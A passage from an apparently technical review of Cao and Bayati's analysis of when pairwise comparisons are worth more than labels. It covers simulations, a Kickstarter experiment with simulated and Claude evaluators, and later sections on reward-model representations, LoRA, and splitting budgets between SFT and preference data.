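Without this factor, the condition can depend on the units of measurement. Take the electric-car example with eight relevant attributes, κ = 1 and a label noise of $5,000. In dollars, σ² is 25 million, far more than 8, so comparisons appear to win easily. In units of $10,000, σ² is 0.25 and labels appear to win. Putting γ back removes the contradiction. For κ = 1, the condition is then roughly

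σ²/γ² > s.

If γ is $3,000, the left side is 2.8 in any currency, so further labels are worth more. Comparisons would be worth more only if the label noise were above about $8,500. For the Mechanical Turk workers, who had a low κ but a λ/γ of only 0.132, the missing factor is about 57. Cao and Bayati's claim that the point-counting task is well inside the region where comparisons are worth more is based on σ and κ, so it is weaker than the ratio suggests.

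### The synthetic simulations

Cao and Bayati checked the theory on simulated regressions with 100 features, ten of which mattered. They ran the two-stage procedure to a precision of 0.1 for each coefficient and counted all the labels and comparisons it used. They then fitted a Lasso to a number of labels equal to that total and compared the two methods' errors. They repeated each setting 30 times, with γ = 1.

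With σ = 2, the two-stage procedure had the smaller median error only up to a κ of about 0.4, far below the break-even point of 0.87 in the worked example. A small part of the difference comes from the definition of precision. An error of 0.1 in each of ten coefficients is an error of about 0.32 in the whole vector, and with that ε the predicted break-even point is 0.80. The other noise levels show a similar discrepancy:

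| Label noise σ | κ at which the formula breaks even | κ at which the simulation broke even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | about 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | about 0.4 |
| 5 | comparisons win at every κ up to 1 | about 0.65 |

Most of the gap comes from the constants and logarithms that the formula omits. With κ = 0.4, an evaluator facing a question 0.1 away from the truth is right 60 percent of the time. The formula gives about 6 comparisons for such a coefficient, but at 60 percent accuracy, the stopping boundary from the previous section requires about 380 answers to settle a single question. The formula for labels also omits factors, such as log d (4.6 here), but they are smaller. The two-stage procedure also needs first-stage labels, which the formula leaves out.

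At the three simulated points where the methods did equally well, the formula still predicts a 4- to 12-fold advantage for comparisons. An analyst should therefore not rely on a predicted advantage of only two- or threefold.

The formula is more useful for predicting how a change in one of the parameters affects the break-even κ. Raising γ from 0.8 to 1.1 should lower the break-even κ by about 0.14, and in the simulation it fell by about 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 should raise it by 0.3, and in the simulation it rose by 0.2. Increasing the number of relevant features from 10 to 20 and then 50 also reduced the range of κ in which comparisons helped, as the s^κ in the ratio implies.

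### The Kickstarter experiment

Cao and Bayati ran a test on real data from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where a campaign receives money only if its pledges reach a stated goal. They collected 71,023 finished campaigns launched between January 2024 and April 2026, and used 56,818 for training and 14,205 for testing. The task was to predict the logarithm of the money pledged divided by the goal, using 9,828 covariates known at launch. About 7,000 of these recorded words in the title and description. The rest covered details such as the goal, category and country, along with financial-market conditions on the launch date.

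One method used all its queries for labels, which here were the recorded results of campaigns. The other used 90 percent for labels and 10 percent for comparisons, so 100 queries gave it 90 results and 10 comparisons. Both methods fitted a Lasso to their labels. The comparison stage then adjusted the coefficients of the features that the Lasso had selected, about 30 with the fewest queries and 67 with the most.

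Ten answers are far too few for the full search procedure, which needs at least eight unanimous answers to reach its stopping boundary on the first question. Cao and Bayati instead used a practical variant that moves the coefficients along one direction at a time and updates its estimate after each answer. The (ε, δ) guarantee does not cover this variant.

Cao and Bayati simulated the evaluator. They fitted a separate Lasso to all 56,818 training campaigns and treated its predictions as an expert's beliefs. In each comparison, the simulated expert chose between two sets of predictions for the same eight campaigns. It tended to choose the set closer to its beliefs, with random errors of scale γ.

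The table gives the average R² on the test campaigns over 30 repetitions, with γ = 0.01. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for a worse one. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. For example, 90 labels and 10 comparisons did as well as 150 labels, so each comparison replaced about 6 labels.

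| Total queries | Labels alone | Labels and comparisons | Labels replaced by one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | 6 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 1.8 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.2 |

Comparisons helped when labels were scarce, made no difference at around 250 queries, and did slightly worse than further labels at 500. The gain at 100 queries is statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from 0.047 to 0.094. From 200 queries on, the intervals include zero, so the loss at 500 is less certain. Comparisons from a much noisier evaluator, with γ = 0.25, helped almost as much, with a gain of 0.060 at 100 queries. Cao and Bayati attribute this to having chosen campaigns on which the two sets of predictions differed widely, which made the comparisons easy.

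They present the crossover as an example of the LNCA condition, because comparisons were most valuable when labels were few and noisy. But the formula doesn't predict this pattern. A larger budget allows a more precise estimate, and finer precision should favour comparisons if κ is below 1. The simulated evaluator judged squared errors, for which the gap between two candidates shrinks in proportion to their distance from the best answer. That makes κ equal to 1, so precision should not matter. The growing number of selected features does make comparisons less valuable, but only by a factor of about 2.2, while the number of labels that a comparison replaced fell about thirtyfold.

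The condition also assumes that the model has already identified the right features from the labels, which is hardly possible with 90 labels and 9,828 covariates. A likelier explanation is that a model fitted to 90 labels is so inaccurate that a few coarse corrections improve it. After 450 labels, the remaining errors are harder to locate with 50 comparisons, and some come from missing features that no comparison can supply. The experiment is evidence that a few comparisons can improve a model trained on too few labels, but it does not test the formula.

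### A DPO-style fit on the same data

Cao and Bayati also tested whether the gain depended on their active search. They kept the same Lasso, selected features, evaluator and budget, but replaced the search with a DPO-style fit. It collected all its comparisons around the initial Lasso model, then fitted the coefficients to them together, with a penalty for moving away from that model.

The DPO-style fit did worse than labels alone at every budget. With γ = 0.01 its R² was −0.019 at 100 queries and 0.218 at 500, compared with −0.009 and 0.249 for labels alone. Cao and Bayati explain that most of its randomly sampled comparisons concerned directions in which the initial model was already accurate, so the answers mainly added noise.

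On the pairs that the active search had chosen, the DPO-style fit reached 0.042 at 100 queries and 0.071 at 150, which was better than labels alone but worse than the active search. From 200 queries on, it was worse than both labels alone and the DPO-style fit on random pairs. Bisection uses several queries along one direction before moving to the next, which suits a step-by-step search but gives a fit of all the coefficients little information about the other directions.

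These results have limited bearing on DPO in language models. Cao and Bayati fit a logistic regression with about 30 coefficients to as few as ten yes-or-no answers. They also fixed the strength of the penalty instead of tuning it at each budget, although they report that the choice made little difference to the overall result.

### Whether the budgets were equal

Both methods in the Kickstarter experiment made the same number of queries, but the comparisons came from a simulated evaluator, which was a model fitted on 56,818 labels. Its test R² was 0.459, far higher than any competing method achieved. The comparisons therefore contained some information from those labels that the label-only method could not use. This is a reasonable way to represent an expert with years of experience, but the result then applies only to people who can find an expert that good.

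The simulated expert was also unusually well suited to the task. It was a linear model of the same covariates as the model it was correcting, so that model could use its comparisons except where they depended on features the Lasso had missed. Cao and Bayati had fitted the expert to the same training set that supplied the campaigns being compared, so its estimates for those campaigns were probably more accurate than they would have been for new ones. They did keep the test campaigns out of its training.

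Each comparison also covered eight campaigns, so a person would have to read eight descriptions and consider sixteen predictions to answer one query. If we count each campaign as a separate judgment, the method with comparisons used 90 labels and 80 judgments at the smallest budget and achieved an R² of 0.062. By interpolation, 170 labels alone would have given about 0.08. Ten comparisons raised R² as much as 60 more labels would have, so the method saves money only if judging a batch of eight costs less than six labels.

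Cao and Bayati call their accounting conservative because a comparison is usually cheaper than a label. That is often true when a person has to produce the label, but on Kickstarter the label is the public result of a finished campaign and costs almost nothing to look up.

In the Kickstarter experiment, the labels came from real outcomes and the comparisons from a simulated expert, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the expert's knowledge and how much from the comparison format. A fairer test would have obtained both labels and comparisons from the same evaluator. The simulated expert could have stated its predictions for the campaigns directly, and the Lasso could have used them as labels. Shah and colleagues ran this kind of test with people.

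### Language models as evaluators

Cao and Bayati then replaced the simulated expert with three of Anthropic's language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. For each of the eight campaigns in a comparison, the model received the name, description, category, country, goal and launch date, and two predicted funding ratios in random order. It also received a few campaigns with known results. It chose one prediction for each campaign, and the majority of the eight choices decided the comparison. The two predictions differed by a factor of 2.5 to 4, to make the choice easier. The table shows the average R² of labels alone over ten repetitions, and how much higher or lower the method with comparisons scored on the same budget.

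| Total queries | R² of labels alone | Change with Haiku | Change with Sonnet | Change with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.019 | +0.063 | +0.086 | +0.084 |
| 150 | 0.038 | +0.046 | +0.064 | +0.054 |
| 200 | 0.102 | +0.006 | +0.009 | +0.012 |
| 250 | 0.136 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.007 |
| 300 | 0.176 | −0.025 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| 500 | 0.249 | −0.141 | −0.037 | −0.057 |

The gains at small budgets are about as large as with the simulated expert, so they did not depend on an evaluator fitted to 56,818 Kickstarter results. The language models also made real mistakes rather than random errors generated by a formula. Sonnet was right in 61 to 69 percent of its choices and Opus in 64 to 70 percent. Haiku's accuracy fell from 59 percent at 100 queries to 52 percent at 300 and above. As the Lasso improved, the candidates came closer to the truth and became harder to compare, which is what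 the theory of accuracy decay predicts.

At a budget of 500 queries, the comparisons lowered R². By interpolation, the 450 labels alone would have given an R² of about 0.23. Adding 50 comparisons by Haiku reduced this to 0.109, and even those by Sonnet and Opus reduced it to 0.212 and 0.192. The practical variant acts on every answer without repeating the question, so an evaluator that is only slightly better than chance can push the coefficients in the wrong direction. The full procedure reduces this risk by repeating questions, but it needs far more than 50 comparisons.

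These runs still can't separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of consulting a knowledgeable evaluator, because each comparison covered eight campaigns and Cao and Bayati did not ask the language models to predict the funding ratios directly. A language model given a campaign's name might also use the campaign's actual result, if that result was in its training data. No people took part, so the runs don't measure human accuracy or time. They do suggest that cheap comparisons by a language model can help when labels are very scarce, provided the developer checks on held-out data whether the comparisons still improve the model.

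### Estimating σ and κ from a pilot

Because nobody knows σ and κ in advance, Cao and Bayati recommend estimating them from a small pilot before committing the whole budget. To estimate σ², the analyst fits a model to the pilot labels and measures the variance of the remaining errors, preferably on labels not used in the fit. To estimate κ, the analyst asks evaluators to compare candidates at various distances from a known answer, records which choices were correct, and fits the same accuracy curve that Cao and Bayati fitted to the Mechanical Turk answers.

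The pilot needs some cases with known answers so that the analyst can tell which choices were correct. It should also include easy and hard comparisons, because accuracy at a single distance can't show how fast accuracy decays.

Small errors in κ greatly change the number of comparisons. In the worked example with σ = 2, s = 10 and ε = 0.1, raising κ by 0.1 doubles it. The Mechanical Turk estimate of κ had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an error of one standard deviation in either direction would change the number by a factor of more than five. Cao and Bayati argue that even an order-of-magnitude estimate of the ratio is a useful guide, much like a signal-to-noise ratio in statistics. They add that when comparisons are very cheap, an analyst can use them without knowing the ratio precisely. The losses at 500 Kickstarter queries are a reason for caution, because comparisons would have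 been a bad choice there even if they were free.

A small pilot can overestimate σ, which makes comparisons look more useful than they are. In the Kickstarter data, a Lasso fitted to 100 labels explains almost none of the variation in new outcomes, so someone running a pilot of that size would attribute nearly all the variation to noise. The Lasso fitted to 56,818 labels leaves only 54 percent unexplained, so the small pilot would overestimate σ² by a factor of at least 1.8. Much of the apparent noise would be the effect of features that the model has missed, and comparisons can't correct for those.

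Both estimates are harder to define for language models. The parameter σ describes the scatter of labels around a correct number, but a demonstration is a whole text, and two very different demonstrations can be equally good. Estimating κ requires comparisons with known correct answers and a measure of distance from the truth. Mathematics problems might supply both, but questions of tone do not. A developer can still use the design of the Kickstarter experiment by dividing a small budget between demonstrations and comparisons in several ways, training a model on each mixture, and testing the models on prompts that were not used to train any of them.

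## When the representation must be adapted first

Comparisons can fail to improve a model because the representation φ lacks something the task needs, a problem that neither σ nor κ captures. A representation is insufficient for a task if no setting of the head parameters θ on top of it gives the desired behaviour. In that case, Cao and Bayati have the developer adapt φ with labelled data before collecting comparisons.

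### A missing feature

Suppose the correct prediction for a case is 2z₁ + z₂, where the features z₁ and z₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that φ contains only z₁. Every available model then predicts θ·z₁, and its mean squared error is

E[(2z₁ + z₂ − θz₁)²] = (2 − θ)² + 1.

Comparisons can lead the analyst to θ = 2, which removes the first term. An error of 1 remains, no matter how reliable the evaluators are or how many questions they answer. The true predictions have a variance of 5, so the best model on this φ explains 80 percent of it.

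Even finding θ = 2 requires care in choosing which cases to judge. On a single case with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the correct prediction is 3, so a bisection search settles on θ = 3, which doubles the mean squared error over all cases from 1 to 2. Judging batches of eight cases, as in the Kickstarter experiment, gets closer, but the best θ for one batch still typically differs from 2 by about 0.4. Repeating the question on the same cases doesn't help, because the answers are already correct for those cases. When z₁ = 0, every θ predicts 0, so the analyst has no differing predictions to show.

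A missing feature is harder to notice if φ contains another feature correlated with it. With a correlation of 0.8 between z₁ and z₂, the best θ is 2.8 and the remaining error is only 0.36, so a test on familiar cases can make a poor representation look nearly adequate. If the model is later used on cases where the two features are uncorrelated, the same θ gives an error of 0.64 + 1 = 1.64.

### Superfluous features

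A superfluous feature does less damage. Suppose φ contains z₁, z₂ and an irrelevant z₃, and the labels have left z₃ with a weight of 0.3. This adds 0.09 to the mean squared error, but comparisons can correct the weight by driving it towards zero. Even so, superfluous features increase the number of comparisons needed. Under the s^(1+κ) bound, adding five of them to ten useful features raises that number by 50 percent if κ is 0 and by 125 percent if κ is 1.

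Cao and Bayati therefore advise keeping too many features rather than too few. For a Lasso, they suggest a milder penalty or an elastic net, which adds a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients.

In sparse regression, the features that a Lasso misses are mostly weak ones. The number of labels needed to detect a coefficient grows with the inverse square of its size, so if a coefficient of 0.5 needs 74 labels, as in the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.1 needs about 1,840. But missing that weaker feature adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. A pre-trained language model, however, may lack a feature that matters a great deal for the new task, because its φ developed to predict the next token and the feature was of little use for that.

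Keeping unnecessary features adds little to the number of comparisons needed only if the learner can work out which ones to ignore. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) studied reward models with a linear head on a fixed φ, where only k of the d head weights are nonzero. With n comparisons, the squared error scales as d/n for a method that ignores this sparsity and as k·log(d/k)/n for the best possible method. For d = 2,048 and k = 100, these rates are 2,048/n and about 302/n, leaving out constants, so exploiting sparsity reduces the number of comparisons needed for the same error nearly sevenfold.

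Yao and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 features. They froze the network and trained only the head, with a Lasso-style penalty on its weights. The penalty raised accuracy on held-out preferences by at least 3 percent. On one of their two datasets, about 92 features kept a nonzero weight after training on 800 comparisons, and about 154 did after 3,200. The penalty weakens as the data grow, so these figures aren't counts of the things people care about. When they trained the whole network, the same penalty added only 0.9 percent, perhaps because selecting features from φ matters less when training can also reshape it.

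### Whether comparisons can build new features

The main objection is that the limit applies only when φ is frozen. RLHF and DPO normally also train the layers that compute φ, so training on comparisons might add the missing feature.

The worked example shows how. Let a reward model compute its single feature as b₁z₁ + b₂z₂, starting from b = (1, 0) and θ = 2. An evaluator compares two responses with the same z₁ and prefers the one whose z₂ is higher by 1. With φ frozen, the two responses look identical, so the comparison cannot change θ. If b can change too, a gradient step of size η on the Bradley-Terry loss adds

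Δb₂ = η · (1 − P) · θ · (z₂⁺ − z₂⁻),

where P is the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice, here 0.5. With η = 0.1, b₂ rises from 0 to 0.1. More such comparisons can bring it to 0.5, where 2(z₁ + 0.5z₂) equals the correct 2z₁ + z₂.

This works because the network still receives z₂ in its input. But comparisons are a poor way to teach a fact that the model hasn't learned. If the model assigns equal probability to 1,000 answers to a question, a random pair of them includes the correct one only once in 500 tries on average, whereas a single demonstration provides it directly.

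Reward models provide the most direct evidence. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* compares several built from Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model. In one version, the backbone (the part of the network that computes φ) was frozen and only a nonlinear head was trained. In the others, the backbone was trained too, either with the ordinary reward loss or with the additional text-generation loss described earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out comparisons from the training collection and on two unfamiliar sets.

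| Comparisons used | What the team trained | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | head and backbone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | the same, with text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | head and backbone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | the same, with text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

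On comparisons from the same collection, ten times as much data did not change the frozen model's score but raised the score of the model with a trained backbone by 3.3 points. The team concludes only that the pre-trained features were insufficient on their own. Together, the two sets of results also suggest that the frozen model had stopped improving by 40,000 comparisons, while the other model could still learn.

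Errors in the test answers make the gap look smaller than it is. The paper cites earlier estimates that 20 to 30 percent of human preference data is noise. If a quarter of the test answers were wrong at random, even a perfect model would score 75 percent. A score of 63.8 would then mean that the frozen model picked the truly better response 78 percent of the time, and a score of 72.1 would mean 94 percent.

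So comparisons can improve φ, at least for recognising good responses, but this result has three limits. Training the backbone improved results on MT-Bench by only 0.9 points with 40,000 comparisons and 1.7 with 400,000, so much of what the model learned was specific to the training collection. The useful information may also have been present in earlier layers already, in which case training only made it accessible. Finally, the result comes from a reward model, which only has to recognise good responses, so it may not extend to a language model that has to write them.

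Other results on frozen backbones are mixed. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a linear reward model predicted 66 percent of human choices in an Anthropic dataset, compared with 62 percent for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so it is a weak baseline, and the linear model would benefit from any advantage in its features. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on frozen features was enough to produce a strong reward model for systems that process both images and text. Cao and Bayati themselves cite work from 2023 in which linear probes on GPT-2's final layer sometimes outperformed full fine-tuning.

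In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million parameters, on a frozen and heavily compressed Llama-3.2-1B, reached only 60 to 61 percent accuracy on the 8,000 comparisons used to train it. This could mean that φ was inadequate, but compression or too little training could also explain the low accuracy.

Cao and Bayati compare the limit on their method to one they see in RLHF, which they say refines capabilities gained in supervised fine-tuning but doesn't create new ones. This claim seems too strong for reward models, since training the backbone on comparisons clearly helped. But the experiment used at least 40,000 comparisons, and few developers with a new task can collect that many. With a few hundred, it is safer to assume that the model needs to have the features already.

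### How to tell whether φ is sufficient

A developer can get a first indication of whether φ needs adapting by training a linear probe on the frozen φ, fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same small labelled set, and comparing the two on held-out examples. Repeating this with, say, 100, 400 and 1,600 labels shows whether the probe is still improving.

| Result on held-out examples | Likely explanation |
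|---|---|
| Probe still improving as labels are added | Too few labels to judge φ |
| Probe has levelled off, fine-tuned model clearly better | φ lacks something, or holds it in a form the probe can't use |
| Both have levelled off at about the same error | φ is sufficient, or both models lack the same thing |
| Probe better than fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning is overfitting or distorting good features |

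Levelling off isn't enough by itself to show that φ is insufficient. Let σ² be the label noise and a the error caused by missing features. With s features and n labels, the probe's held-out squared error is roughly

(σ² + a) × (1 + s/n).

With s = 20, σ² = 1 and a complete φ, the error falls from 1.2 at 100 labels to 1.05 at 400 and 1.01 at 1,600. If φ is missing a feature with a = 1, the error falls from 2.4 to 2.1 and 2.03 at the same label counts. Both curves flatten in the same way, so a developer who sees only the second curve can't tell whether the labels are noisy or φ is incomplete.

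Repeated labels can separate the two. If two people independently label each input, half the average squared difference between their labels estimates σ². In the second case this estimate would be about 1, well below the probe's final error of 2, so the difference has to come from the model or from a bias that both people share. For comparisons, agreement between evaluators is a similar but rougher benchmark.

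The test set also has to be large enough. At about 65 percent accuracy, 500 held-out comparisons give a standard error of 2.1 points for each model, so a five-point gap, like the one between the frozen and trained backbones at 40,000 comparisons, could be hard to distinguish from chance. *Regularizing Hidden States* used about 8,000 comparisons for this test, which reduces the standard error to about half a point.

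*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that the depth of the probe affects which signals the head picks up, so a developer who tries only the last layer may reject a model that has the right features in an earlier layer. The held-out examples should also include inputs unlike those in training, because good accuracy on familiar questions hid the weaknesses of Yang and Park's city models.

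The test works better for a reward model than for a model that writes text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest had 8,192 features and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a linear head would need 8,192 weights to score responses but about 537 million to predict tokens. The token-predicting head could easily overfit a few hundred demonstrations, so training it on them would reveal little about φ. For a model that writes text, a developer can instead probe φ for properties the task requires, such as whether a clause in a contract is binding.

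Linear probing is an established technique, and Yao and colleagues mention it as a baseline before full fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze's experiment is good evidence that probe accuracy predicts how well a fully fine-tuned model will generalize, although they studied factual relations, not preferences. Treating a flat probe curve as a signal to adapt φ rests on the regression argument above. The frozen Gemma results are consistent with this interpretation, but that team did not use the curve to choose between Cao and Bayati's two branches and then check the choice. These experiments also do not establish how large the gap must be before adaptation is worthwhile.

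### Continued pre-training and mid-training

If φ represents a whole domain poorly, a developer can continue pre-training on text from that domain. This needs no labels because the loss is still next-token prediction, but it can take a very large amount of text. To make coding models, Askell and colleagues trained general models on 400 billion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of Python. They had about 45 billion distinct tokens of code, so the models went through the code slightly more than twice.

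Mid-training is a more recent name for a similar stage between general pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. During this stage, developers give more weight to selected material, such as code, mathematics or specialist documents, usually mixed with general text.

This training builds features that help predict the chosen text, which may not be the features the task needs. Medical notes can teach a model to distinguish between drugs with similar names, since confusing them leads to bad predictions, but may teach it little about whether a reply to a frightened patient is kind. To teach kindness, a developer needs text in which it affects what comes next, or labels and comparisons that address it directly.

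Continued pre-training can also make a model forget earlier abilities that the new data don't exercise. The usual precaution is to keep some general text in the training mixture. Askell and colleagues mention earlier evidence that larger models forget less.

Training on more text does not always repair φ. In Yang and Park's small city models, supplying the missing statements after pre-training did not help. Large language models may behave differently, but this result is a reason to repeat the probe after continued pre-training instead of assuming that φ has improved.

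### New and existing labels together

Cao and Bayati recommend mixing new labels with existing ones. The new labels show what was missing, while the existing labels add data and help preserve what the model could already do.

The way existing and new labels are combined matters. Suppose 900 existing labels come from a task whose correct prediction is 2z₁, and 100 new labels come from one whose correct prediction is 2z₁ + z₂. A single regression on all 1,000 labels gives z₂ a weight of about 0.1 instead of 1, because z₂ is irrelevant to nine out of ten labels. The mean squared error on the new task is then about 0.81, hardly better than leaving z₂ out. With a separate head for each task, the existing labels can still improve the estimate of shared features without pulling the weight on z₂ towards zero, though only the 100 new labels provide evidence that z₂ matters.

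A language model does not usually need a separate head for each task, because the prompt can indicate the task. A developer can mix old and new demonstrations as long as the prompts distinguish them. If the same prompt appears with a long formal answer in the old data and a short casual one in the new data, the model learns to give some answers of each kind.

SFT on demonstrations needs far less data than continued pre-training, but each new demonstration takes human time. A narrow task may need fewer demonstrations than InstructGPT did, though the number depends on how much the representation φ has to change.

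*Regularizing Hidden States* combines the two kinds of data in another way, through a text-generation loss. The version that worked best also trains the model to produce the preferred response in each pair, so each comparison serves as a demonstration too. In the paper's tests, protecting the inherited features this way helped more than using ten times as many comparisons. Accuracy on both unfamiliar test sets was higher with 40,000 comparisons and this loss than with 400,000 comparisons without it. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, a version built on Mistral-7B scored 78.3 with 40,000 comparisons and the text-generation loss, and 76.3 with 400,000 comparisons and the ordinary loss.

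The text-generation loss also helped when the team used the reward models to train a language model. With ordinary reward models, the language model's scores kept rising, but its scores from a separate, larger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, soon fell. With the text-generation loss, both scores rose. The larger model also supplied the comparisons, so the experiment used no new human judgments.

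### Low-rank adapters and added features

A developer can also limit how much of the network changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable correction:

W′ = W + BA.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes adapting a reward model by adding a correction BA to a d × d weight matrix W, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. For d = 2,048 and r = 8, the correction has 32,768 trainable weights, compared with about 4.2 million weights in W.

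A low-rank correction can still add a missing feature. In the worked example, the layer that computes φ has weights W = (1, 0), so it passes on z₁ and discards z₂. A rank-1 correction with B = 1 and A = (0, 0.5) changes φ to z₁ + 0.5z₂, which is sufficient for a head with θ = 2. If an earlier layer has discarded z₂, an adapter at this layer can't recover it.

An adapter limits what training changes, but the developer still needs labels, domain text or comparisons to train it. A small rank r suits small datasets because it leaves fewer weights to fit. Forgetting is easier to undo because removing BA restores the original model exactly, but the model can still perform worse on its old tasks while the adapter is active.

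*Tiny Reward Models* (2025) gives some evidence that this restriction can help. The team trained reward models from ModernBERT, a text-encoding language model with versions of 150 and 400 million parameters. They tried full fine-tuning and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of weights separately. DoRA did significantly better on reasoning. They also froze the lower layers to preserve general language features. They varied several settings together and left separate tests of each method to later work, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from DoRA. The result also covers only one task and models far smaller than a typical chat model.

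Sometimes a developer already knows what φ is missing and can measure it directly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* describes a reward model that adds explicit features f to the network's own vector h:

r = w·h + v·f + an interaction between h and f.

In the worked example, supplying z₂ as f removes the remaining error without changing the network. The interaction lets the importance of an explicit feature depend on the text, so length could count against a chat reply but not against a contract. This approach works for features a program can count or check, such as length or whether code passes its tests, but it helps little with a missing feature like tact.

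### Preference-model pre-training

A large enough set of comparisons can itself adapt φ. In 2021, Askell and colleagues added a stage called preference-model pre-training between ordinary pre-training and training on human comparisons. They drew millions of pairs from public sources that reflect people's preferences, including Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on small datasets for other tasks, such as choosing the better summary, the more sensible continuation of a story or the correct moral judgment.

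With 500 pairs for the new task, training on public comparisons first significantly improved accuracy in models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. We would expect this if the models had learned features from the public comparisons that they would otherwise have had to learn from the new ones. Accuracy also improved when the public data had little in common with the new task, so the features were fairly general.

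Askell and colleagues found that simple good-or-bad judgments worked better than rankings for this stage, although they had expected rankings to work best because the model would later have to rank responses. They turned each pair into two training examples, teaching the model to prefer the tag "good" to "bad" for the better text and "bad" to "good" for the worse text. Accuracy on the later tasks was on average 5 percent higher with 500 pairs and 2 percent higher with 5,000 than after pre-training on rankings. They suggest that a model trained on rankings learns one particular order, which it may have to unlearn when a new task orders responses differently. An experiment on synthetic data appeared to support this explanation.

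These results are consistent with the estimate that a few hundred comparisons are too few to build features, because the features came from millions of pairs. The method was affordable because the public had already produced the judgments. For a specialist task with no comparable public record, a developer would have to pay for judgments, and the money would probably be better spent on demonstrations or domain text.

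The 2021 models were much weaker than current ones, and a modern instruction-tuned model has usually already had several kinds of preference training. Training on a new task therefore has a better starting point, but the model may also have more to unlearn.

### Why earlier comparisons may not be enough

If a developer collects comparisons first and adapts φ afterwards, some of that work may be wasted. Head weights found by a search lose their meaning once φ changes, just as θ₀ does. Suppose the old φ was z₁ and the search found θ = 2. Suppose also that the adapted features are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, with correct weights 1.5 and 0.5. The old estimate matches neither weight.

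The judgments remain valid after the model is adapted. If an evaluator preferred a prediction of $41,000 to one of $52,000 for a particular car, that is still evidence about the car's value, and a choice between two written replies still records which one the evaluator preferred. A developer who has kept the texts can run them through the adapted model and train a new head on the old comparisons, without asking anyone to judge them again. For DPO, the developer would also recompute the probabilities under the new reference model.

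But the old comparisons may concern the wrong outputs. An actively chosen question is useful because it targets the old model's uncertainty, and the adapted model may be uncertain about other things. With language models, the old pairs also contain the old model's mistakes. If the old model often invented legal citations and the adapted model rarely does, comparisons that penalize invented citations are of little further use. The adapted model may also have acquired a new habit that no one has judged yet, such as adding so many qualifications that its advice is hard to find.

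Askell and colleagues found some evidence that the origin of the texts matters. In one experiment, they replaced the worse human-written text in each public pair with text from a language model. Pre-training on these pairs transferred significantly better to choosing story continuations and somewhat better to choosing summaries, but results on moral judgments were mixed. They suspect this is because the first two tasks included model-written text, as the new pairs did, while the moral judgments did not.

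In a more recent example, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that retraining the reward model on verified outputs from an image-captioning model made it better at selecting that model's best captions but less accurate on a general benchmark. A reward model that still scores well on old comparisons may therefore be a poor guide to the adapted model's responses. The easiest check is to collect a small batch of comparisons on the new responses and see how often the old reward model predicts them. If it does much worse than on its old test set, the developer needs fresh comparisons.

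## Dividing training data between demonstrations and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran the closest test of Cao and Bayati's rule on language models. They asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget between demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for preference fine-tuning. In some runs, they skipped SFT and trained a pre-trained model directly on comparisons, as the first branch of the rule recommends when φ fits. They did not measure whether φ fitted each task, so the study can test the order of training but not the choice of branch.

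### Four tasks under a fixed budget

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models more than 1,000 times, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each run trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, give helpful replies, follow precise instructions, or solve grade-school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of each budget. For example, with 10,000 examples and 25 percent demonstrations, they trained a model with SFT on 2,500 demonstrations and then with DPO on 7,500 pairs. Both stages used LoRA adapters, so training could change φ.

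Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more, mixtures did better, and the best ones usually contained more comparisons than demonstrations. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25 percent SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75 percent share. In mathematics, though, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), another form of preference fine-tuning, showed similar patterns.

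People did not make all of these comparisons directly. For helpfulness, the team paired the responses with the highest and lowest average ratings in an existing dataset. For mathematics, GPT-4o scored solutions from 1 to 5. It gave 5 to a correct solution in the exact format, 4 to a correct solution with a formatting flaw, and 3 to a wrong solution in the right format. Some of the mathematics pairs may therefore have trained the model more on format than on arithmetic.

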